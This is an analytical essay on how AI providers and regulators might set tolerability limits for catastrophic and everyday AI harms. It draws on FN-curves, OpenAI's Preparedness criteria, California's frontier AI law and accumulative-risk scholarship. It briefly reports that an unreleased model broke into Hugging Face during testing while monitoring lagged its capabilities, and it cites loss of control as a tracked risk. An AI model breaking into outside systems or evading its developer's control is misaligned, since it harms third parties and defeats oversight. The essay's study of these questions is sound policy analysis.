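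An equity rule is the natural choice for biased hiring. Applicants have a claim to equal treatment whatever it costs the provider and however small each loss is, so multiplying $500 by 2 million doesn't capture their complaint. The provider still needs a measurable limit, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups in how often the software rejects qualified applicants. HSE observes that equity rules often turn into maximum levels of risk.

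The provider could then breach its limit on hiring harms and have to fix the software before it spent anything on a bigger expected harm elsewhere. Someone who ranks risks by expected harm would call that a waste of money. Someone who believes in limits would reply that the applicants' claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on the provider's other problems.

### Whether a large accident is worse than many small ones

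On a line with a slope of −1, accidents with ten times the deaths are permitted a tenth as often. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that an event anywhere on such a line carries the same risk, if risk means frequency multiplied by deaths. Some governments have chosen steeper lines. The Netherlands long used a slope of −2 as its guide for hazardous installations, so accidents with ten times the deaths had to be 100 times less frequent. Accidents killing 10 or more people could happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents killing 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

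A steeper line expresses *catastrophe aversion*, the view that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. The slope makes a large difference far from HSE's 50-death point. A line with a slope of −2 through that point would allow an event that kills 2 million people once in 8 trillion years, and entry A would be 400 million times too frequent. No provider could show that it had met that limit, or even the looser one of 1 in 200 million, so in practice either limit would amount to a ban on any system that could cause the event.

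Many people seem to be averse to catastrophe. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare two situations with the same expected number of deaths. In one, exactly one unidentified member of a group would die. In the other, each member would face an independent risk of death, so more than one could die. Most people preferred the first, which rules out a larger toll. But one survey about small numbers of deaths is weak support for applying the same aversion to risks that could kill millions.

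In its withdrawn guidance, the regulator HSE also said that recent research had questioned building aversion to large accidents into risk calculations, and it preferred to measure societal risk by expected deaths. Aversion is easier to defend for an accident so large that survivors lose hospitals, government and food supplies, because counting only the deaths during the event would miss much of the harm. But a provider can include those losses in the harm column without also giving each death more weight.

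### Objections from decision theory

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that FN lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof using two invented systems.

Suppose that accidents killing N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years on average, and another has an accident that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each is exactly at its limit. If one company owns both and has them assessed together, the allowance for the two systems is 2/N, so accidents killing 10 or more people may happen 0.2 times a year. They happen 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, which is 55% of the allowance. For accidents killing 100 or more, the figure is 50%.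 The combined assessment puts the systems well within the limit, although neither is any safer.

This happens because an FN line tests only the worst point on a system's curve. Under the extended HSE line, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people, and is expected once every 5,000 years, averages 0.01 deaths a year. A plant that sits on the line at every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths averages about 0.075. Both are just tolerable, although the second kills more than seven times as many people on average. Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises average harm, or "expected disutility". Under that rule, harms add up, so regrouping the systems makes no difference.

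The objection also has a practical form in an AI register. A provider whose entry fails a cap could split it into four scenarios, each with a quarter of the probability, so that each one passes. HSE prevents this for chemicals by treating everything under one company's control on a site as a single activity. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the unit could be a model, a company or the whole industry. If 20 providers each had entry A at a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

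Supporters can accept the mathematics and still keep the limits. Combining the two systems in the example changes the result by less than a factor of two, which hardly matters for an entry 10,000 times over the limit. Supporters can also use the limits only to exclude the worst risks and then compare the rest by expected harm, which is roughly how HSE's middle region works. The inconsistency would still affect entries close to a limit, which are the ones people argue about.

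Separate limits try both to share risk fairly and to avoid catastrophe, but Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that these aims conflict. Suppose one plan will certainly kill one of two workers and leave the other safe, while a second gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected toll is one death either way. Someone who wants to divide the risk fairly will choose the second plan and accept a 25% chance that both die, while someone who wants above all to avoid the double loss will choose the first. Keeney proved more generally that any rule that scores outcomes only by the number of deaths and favours equal sharing of risk must also prefer a gamble to a certain toll with the same expected number of deaths.

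AI providers face a version of this conflict when they release a model in stages. Starting with a few thousand testers helps keep mass harm under a cap, because a hidden fault can harm fewer people, but those testers carry more of the risk than anyone else. Releasing to everyone at once would share the risk more equally.

The conflict is less damaging to a register with two limits than it first appears, because Keeney's proof concerns one scoring rule that depends only on the death toll. An individual limit applies to each person's risk before anyone knows the outcome. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later separated fairness in the risks people face from fairness in who eventually dies. The provider can require every tester's risk to stay below 1 in 10,000 and also cap the chance of mass harm, and many release plans would satisfy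 both limits. The two aims conflict again when the provider has to choose among those plans.

### Deciding which test an entry faces

Separate limits work only if someone sorts the entries first. In 2002 the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed six classes of risk, named after figures from Greek myth, and matched them to three styles of management. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?*, a blog post about the scheme, explains the pairing. Damocles risks have extreme consequences and well-known probabilities, so ordinary risk-based limits suit them. Cyclops risks are also in the risk-based group, but precautionary measures fit them better because their probabilities are poorly known. Pythia and Pandora risks call for precaution because both their probability and their damage are highly uncertain. Cassandra and Medusa risks call for public discussion,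 because people ignore Cassandra risks, whose effects come late, and fear Medusa risks, which experts consider small.

A biological attack with help from a chatbot looks like a Cyclops risk, since its possible damage is easier to estimate than its probability. A slow loss of judgement among users would be closer to Cassandra. These classes are useful because they reflect what people know about a risk as well as its size, and because they allow responses other than a hard numerical cap. However, the scheme does not set the caps, and risks move between classes as evidence improves. Providers that prefer discussion to a limit also have a reason to classify their risks as Cassandra.

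The British government instead separates risks by how quickly they develop. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term risks in seven themes and complements the National Risk Register, which covers the most serious acute risks. The register's new edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), assesses likelihood and potential impact. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which covers the full spectrum of AI risks, including scenarios where people lose control of AI.

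A harm's speed of onset does not correspond to its size. Losing control of an AI system could be sudden, while biased hiring is chronic. The acute register also includes harms that AI makes worse, though it does not list AI itself as the risk. Its 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The same technology can therefore appear on three official lists. The department's register comes closest to the single inventory that supporters of separate limits want, but the minister described a list of risks and did not mention limits.

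### Proposed limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they reduced them. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued later that year that companies should base these thresholds on risk, meaning likelihood and impact. Companies would then use the thresholds to set limits on what a model is able to do, because abilities are easier to test than risk. The proposal focuses on the danger that the most advanced models pose to public safety, so it largely leaves out harms such as biased hiring.

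*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in more detail. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead limit the probability of a described scenario, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then breaks the path to harm into steps and asks experts to estimate each one. It uses these estimates to set two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous the model has become and one for how well the safeguards must work at that point.

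For entry A, the danger measure might be how much the model helps novices in a test of laboratory planning, and the safeguard measure might be the share of dangerous requests that the filters stop. The developer's tolerance and the model's score together determine how strong the filters must be. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice the developer's main choice is how capable a model to build.

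The 10% figure only illustrates the format, but if the attack on infrastructure killed 50 people, HSE's limit would be 500 times stricter. Campos and colleagues cite American aviation, where the regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They would prefer regulators to set AI tolerances too, through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own and justify any departure from other industries' tolerances. Their procedure could apply to any known risk, since developers may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. But their worked examples are attacks on infrastructure, cybercrime and weapons.

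*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes everyday harms. The group at the University of California, Berkeley, began with malicious uses of advanced capabilities and widened the scope after workshops with outside experts. The eight categories include discrimination, toxic content, persuasion and manipulation, and socioeconomic disruption, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of human oversight. Raman and colleagues argue that a narrow focus on future misuse would leave companies unaccountable for slower damage, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. Entries A, C and D fit these categories easily. Entry B fits less well because ordinary mistakes have no category of their own, although the definition of intolerable risk includes system failures.

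Raman and colleagues cover risks broadly, but they offer guidance and recommended thresholds without drawing red lines. They also accept that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a wide range instead of a line. If experts put entry A anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year, the provider could not say whether the entry met HSE's 50-death limit, which falls inside that range. The extended limit of 1 in 200 million would be easier to apply, because even the lowest estimate is 1,000 times higher. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", which would mean treating entry A as failing the 50-death limit.

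### The limits that companies have stated

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. For setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the 12 expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none documented a process for deciding what to tolerate.

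Some companies specify the severity part of a risk limit. Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, and xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI also defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. The provider in the example could learn from such a definition that an attack killing 2 million people counts as severe, and still not know whether a 1 in 20,000 chance per year was too high.

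The scores should be discounted somewhat. Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, which produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, and they took their criteria from that framework. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a policy differs from their own proposal. They call it an aspirational benchmark and accept that scoring involves judgement. They also scored only the commitments written in the policies, so a company with good internal limits and a vague document would score badly. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. But the finding that no company gives a probability with a severity does not depend on how the assessors weighted their criteria, and anyone can check it against the documents.

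Most of the 12 companies track only two to four kinds of risk in these policies, typically weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The policies contain no limits on bias or bad advice, though the companies may address these in documents that Stelling and colleagues did not score. The industry's existing limits are therefore mostly for tail risks, and even those lack numerical probabilities.

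Companies have a reason to leave the numbers out, because a regulator could enforce a precise tolerance more easily than a promise to avoid "severe" harm. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, and the EU's code of practice also relies on such documents. Stelling and colleagues also found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Two providers with such clauses could each relax their safeguards because the other had done so, and both would still be following their own policies. HSE's limits, by contrast, do not change when a neighbouring plant becomes more dangerous.

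## The case for a separate list of catastrophic risks

The limits AI companies have published apply to only a few tail risks, and some people think this is right. They want a separate list for catastrophic risks, with strict entry conditions and tests that a provider must finish before releasing a model. The provider would deal with everyday harms through product rules, complaints and updates.

The main argument for a separate list is that a provider has to judge its safeguards against catastrophic risks before release. A provider can correct a chatbot that gives wrong health advice (entry B in the four-entry example) and spare later users. But the first clear sign of a biological attack (entry A) may be the attack itself, and the provider cannot then recall instructions that an attacker has copied.

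Supporters also worry that everyday harms will draw managers' attention away from catastrophic risks. Entry B would lead to complaints, lawsuits and news stories every year, while entry A would lead to none in 19,999 years out of 20,000. Managers who discuss both in one meeting can easily spend the meeting on the harm that already has victims. On a short list of catastrophes, entry A would compete for their attention only with other risks that have no victims yet.

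With a separate list, nobody has to compare the biological attack with the biased hiring software. In one register with separate limits, the two are still a few rows apart and anyone can compare them. The conditions for entry to the separate list become very important, because a risk that fails them is never put through the tests.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published the clearest set of conditions. Under the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks three areas of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

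For each area on this list, OpenAI sets two thresholds that affect whether it releases a model. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, for example by helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

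An ability gets onto the list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: a plausible scenario in this area would cause severe harm.
4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools available in about 2021.
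5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm at once, or the harm becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to "remediate" it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It explains in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The footnote contains no evidence that a longer list would have drawn attention away from the worst risks.

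None of the five criteria includes a probability. A risk counts as plausible if someone can trace a path to the harm, so a risk with a 1 in 20,000 chance qualifies just as one with a 1 in 20 chance does. The provider therefore does not have to guess the likelihood of something that has never happened. But it also cannot tell from the list which risk is most urgent, or when a risk has become small enough to remove.

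The second criterion can exclude a risk for reasons unrelated to its size. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its "Research Categories", a kind of waiting list for risks that need better tests or a clearer account of how the harm would happen. It did so partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. A biological attack is easier to test for. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release, and include questions about solving laboratory problems.

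### What counts as irremediable

The fifth criterion does the most to exclude everyday harms. A harm has to meet only one of its two conditions, so a slow harm can still qualify if nobody can feasibly repair it. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it thinks rapid, hard-to-follow progress in AI might have consequences that nobody could undo.

Entry A easily meets the criterion. OpenAI expects that a new pathogen of the most dangerous class could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences. Entry B is harder to classify because "remediate" can mean two things. The provider can fix the fault by changing the model, but it cannot undo the 100 deaths. OpenAI's wording suggests the first meaning, because it concerns whether severe harms become inevitable, and a provider that corrects its model in time can prevent thousands of deaths.

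Without this criterion, the severity threshold might not exclude entry B, because OpenAI's definition has no time limit. If the example's error rate applied to the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, about 700 would die each year, or 2,100 in three years, which is enough to count as "thousands" of deaths. Entry B would probably still fail the fourth criterion, because people were already getting wrong health advice online in 2021.

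The criterion excludes any harm that somebody could feasibly put right, even if nobody is doing so. It excludes the harm in entry C because the provider could correct the hiring software and pay the rejected applicants. But most of those applicants will never learn why they were rejected, and the harm could continue for years. A provider that relies on the criterion therefore needs another process to detect and correct such harms.

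### Persuasion leaves the list

OpenAI's list once included persuasion, an ability much closer to everyday harm. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, would have rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion and did not place it on the waiting list.

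In its summary *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion partly through the Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. Its work on users' emotional well-being and on bias in its products is also outside the framework. Something like entry D, the manipulative replies that make users dependent, would therefore come under this other work, as would entry C.

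OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It believed that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws requiring labels that show where AI-made content came from. It also said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but not which of the five criteria they failed. OpenAI published the criteria and dropped persuasion in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria led to the decision or followed from it.

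In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report for Fortune that an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and is more amorphous and ambivalent than helping with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories, which gives some support to the claim that persuasion is ambivalent, since the same ability can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. However, OpenAI says the abilities it does track may also have benefits, such as helping to find cures and protect computer systems.

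Critics objected to the decision for different reasons. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about a trend of companies no longer prioritising a risk just as their systems come close to posing it.

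The blogger thezvi made the most detailed criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He concluded that only the fifth criterion could explain the exclusion. He accepted its purpose, because a harm that people can deal with after it starts does not need the same preparation. But he argued that persuasion might not be that kind of harm, because people who have been persuaded may not want to stop or undo what is happening, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that it was not persuasive.

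His argument is about a far stronger ability than anything in entry D, where each user loses a few hours of healthy life. It is still a problem for OpenAI's position, because the criteria require only a plausible path to severe harm, so the company cannot exclude extreme persuasion merely because no model has shown it yet. OpenAI could reply that it has no reliable test for the ability, but that would be a reason to put persuasion on the waiting list, as it did with nuclear weapons.

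thezvi also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought of yet, which the first version treated as a category of their own. Under the new approach, OpenAI revises the list when it learns of a new danger. This is a cost of any list with strict conditions for entry, because a danger without a known path or a test cannot meet them.

### A partial return, without thresholds

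Thirteen months later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's other three areas are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet its legal obligations, mainly under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

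OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risk areas. For each of those, it has three tiers that describe what a model can do, compares models with them before release, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. OpenAI thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests before it.

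This matters because the tiers connect a risk to a release decision. OpenAI commits to holding a model back if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which it judges by reviewing the tiers. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Manipulation is back on a list of catastrophic risks, but it lacks the thresholds that made the list useful, so OpenAI cannot take that precaution for it.

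The new category also fits entry D badly. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. In entry D the product itself makes users dependent, perhaps because the provider trained it on replies that people liked, and nobody is running a campaign.

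In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind thus treats manipulation as an ability that a developer can look for in a model, an approach OpenAI had given up five months earlier. The harm must still be severe, so entry D, at 17.5 hours per user, would probably not qualify.

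In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky, but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. The version that replaced it in February 2026 is still about catastrophic risks, so gradual harm to users would need to be covered in another document.

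### More than 50 deaths from a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The four entries differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

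| Entry | Large enough? | Single incident? | Conduct covered by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | Yes, 2 million deaths | Yes | Yes, help with a weapon |
| B. Wrong health advice | Yes, about 100 deaths a year | No, the deaths come one at a time | No |
| C. Biased hiring screening | No, exactly $1 billion, and in lost income | No, 2 million separate losses | No |
| D. Manipulative replies | No deaths or property loss | No | No |

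Only entry A qualifies, although all four entries have the same expected cost of $1 billion. If entry B killed 10,000 people a year, it would still fail the second and third conditions, while an attack that killed 51 people would meet all three. The three conditions therefore depend first on how concentrated a harm is, and only then on how large it is.

The word "incident" is open to interpretation. Suppose all the deaths in entry B came from one faulty update that the provider released on a single day. A victim's lawyer might call the update one incident, while the provider's lawyer might count 100 separate conversations. The question would not matter under California's law, which does not cover bad advice. It could matter under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says systemic risk "includes" risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, leaving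 open whether other severe harms count too.

The law sets no minimum probability. An attack with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year is foreseeable, but a court or regulator would have to decide whether the risk is "material". OpenAI's criteria and most companies' published limits also lack a minimum probability.

OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for the size of the harm. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times the legal one for financial damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under the law but not as severe harm under the framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the framework may use a different definition of catastrophic risk.

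### The promised rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was replacing the 2025 list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to two events. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was also early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

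The Astra case is good evidence for a separate list. OpenAI paused some work on the model because it *might* have crossed a threshold the company had written down more than a year before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a two-week pause in training and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. The company also accepted closer monitoring, which requires about 20% extra computing according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A mid-table entry on a list of 1,700 risks would be very unlikely to have that effect, although the break-in itself was probably also a strong motive.

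The same events show a weakness of thresholds, which do not protect anyone if the company does not realise that a model is close to one. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 version. No new version appears to have come out by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release but has no new framework in its title or headings.

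Nobody outside OpenAI can know yet how the new version will treat diffuse harms. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite all concern models becoming too capable for the old safeguards, so it would be surprising if the new version brought persuasion back. The Next Web reports that outside organisations will take part in the revision, which would give critics of the 2025 decision a chance to raise it again.

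On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, one of the places to which it had moved persuasion, around five values, including human agency. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This addresses entry D more directly than anything in the two frameworks, but OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI can still sell a model that falls short of the Model Spec, but it has undertaken to hold back a model that crosses a Preparedness threshold without adequate safeguards.

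### Harms that fit neither list

A company may still do a lot of work on a harm that doesn't qualify for its list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI investigates influence operations and studies its users' well-being, and a company may well spend more on such problems than on biological weapons. Supporters of a separate list can fairly say that critics are wrong to treat leaving a risk off the list as ignoring it.

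The harder cases are those that no other process was designed to catch. Entry B is one, because the wrong advice is an ordinary mistake. Rules against misuse won't catch it, since the user has done nothing wrong, and neither will a search for coordinated campaigns. Harms that build up slowly are another, because each month's damage looks fixable and nobody is responsible for adding it up. A provider with a single register would at least have a row and a named owner for each of these.

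The provider could answer by keeping a second list for everyday harms, with conditions as strict as those on the first. For entry D, it could decide in advance to withdraw any update that exceeds the cap on manipulative replies. This would keep the first list short and focused and give diffuse harms their own trigger.

A separate list would not settle how to divide resources between the two lists. If the provider keeps 14 of its 20 safety staff on entry A, it has judged that this risk deserves more than twice as much effort as the other three combined, and with two lists it does not have to write down why.

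## The case that everyday harms can build up into catastrophe

Supporters of the fourth view think that an everyday harm and a catastrophe are sometimes the same risk, an *accumulative* one, at different times. In the four-entry example, manipulative replies (entry D) take a few hours of healthy life from each affected user this year. After 20 such years, the same product might leave a population that struggles to make decisions without a chatbot and copes badly with a crisis that earlier generations would have got through. Keeping two lists assumes that a harm stays the kind it was when it was first recorded, so neither list would have a row for the path from one to the other.

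### Small disruptions and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

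She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario goes roughly as follows.

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda spoil public information until rational debate is nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
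3. Mass surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships, and people start to censor themselves.
4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% come to control over 70% of global wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
6. People no longer believe what they are told, so unrest spreads and governments cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

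Much of the damage in the first four steps is the kind companies now treat as everyday harm. Large blackouts are also common entries on official risk registers. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, with a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout does far more damage because of the harm that built up in the years before it.

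The scenario's trigger is less convincing. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society, but her scenario uses a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier erosion and how much from the attack.

### Losing influence without a collapse

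In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that needs no trigger and might do no visible damage for a long time. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

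AI could remove the economy's dependence on human labour. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, wages shrink, so ordinary people's preferences have less influence on what the economy produces. A company that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that does not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

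A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to the public. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology despite the harm to its followers.

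Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A register that treats risks one row at a time can miss such effects, since a treatment for unemployment could worsen the risk to citizens' political power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say in how society is run, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to capture in a risk register. Crime might fall, public services improve and incomes rise, so a register that counted deaths, dollars and healthy years would show improvement every year while people lost the ability to change course.

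Everyday harms could build up into catastrophe even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so a provider that tested only its own model would find nothing wrong. A single company's register is therefore a poor place to record the whole risk. A government would have to be responsible for the entry, with each provider recording its own contribution.

### Weak societies and ordinary shocks

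The same idea appeared in research on global disasters before the current AI boom. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that their field concentrated on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. They proposed that researchers treat risk as a product of three factors:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is weakness within society, such as buildings that fall down, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. Some hazards are large enough to end civilisation by themselves, but a minor one might be enough if vulnerability or exposure is extreme. These slower, more complex collapses are the "boring" apocalypses, which the three scholars think resemble what historians find when they study fallen civilisations.

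Liu and colleagues also describe how everyday AI harms could contribute to a catastrophe that AI does not cause. Job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could make the public so anxious and distrustful that governments pass rash laws or stop cooperating. The world would be worse at handling climate change or a dangerous organism, whoever made it.

Their formula applies directly to the four-entry example. Suppose years of wrong health advice (entry B) and dependence on chatbots (entry D) have left people less willing or able to follow public health instructions, so the biological attack in entry A would kill 3 million people instead of 2 million. Entry A's expected deaths then rise from 100 to 150 a year. Entries B and D have added those 50 expected deaths, worth $500 million a year at the example's prices, but neither of their rows includes that cost.

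The 3 million figure is invented, and there is no agreed way to measure society's vulnerability. Liu and colleagues use the formula mainly to sort causes. They accept that their approach complicates the subject and that trying to reduce one weakness may create others. But they warn that only removing hazards may bring symbolic safety, in which society feels secure but becomes more fragile.

### A stock that runs down under the limit

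A yearly rating can fail to show that harm is accumulating, even when every figure in it is accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 10,000 professionals who can check an AI system's decisions without help from AI. Each year 6% retire and training replaces them, so the number would normally hold steady. Heavy use of AI removes another 4% a year, because people who stop checking lose the skill. The register sets a limit of 500 people lost per year.

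The number left after *t* years is 10,000 × 0.96ᵗ.

| End of year | People left | Lost that year | Share of the yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5 | 8,154 | 340 | 68% |
| 10 | 6,648 | 277 | 55% |
| 15 | 5,421 | 226 | 45% |
| 17 | 4,996 | 208 | 42% |

Now suppose that below 5,000 people there are too few teachers, so training can replace only 3% a year. The country passes that point in year 17. Even if AI providers then fixed their products completely, retirement would still outpace training, and the number would keep falling by 3% a year, to about 3,700 a decade later.

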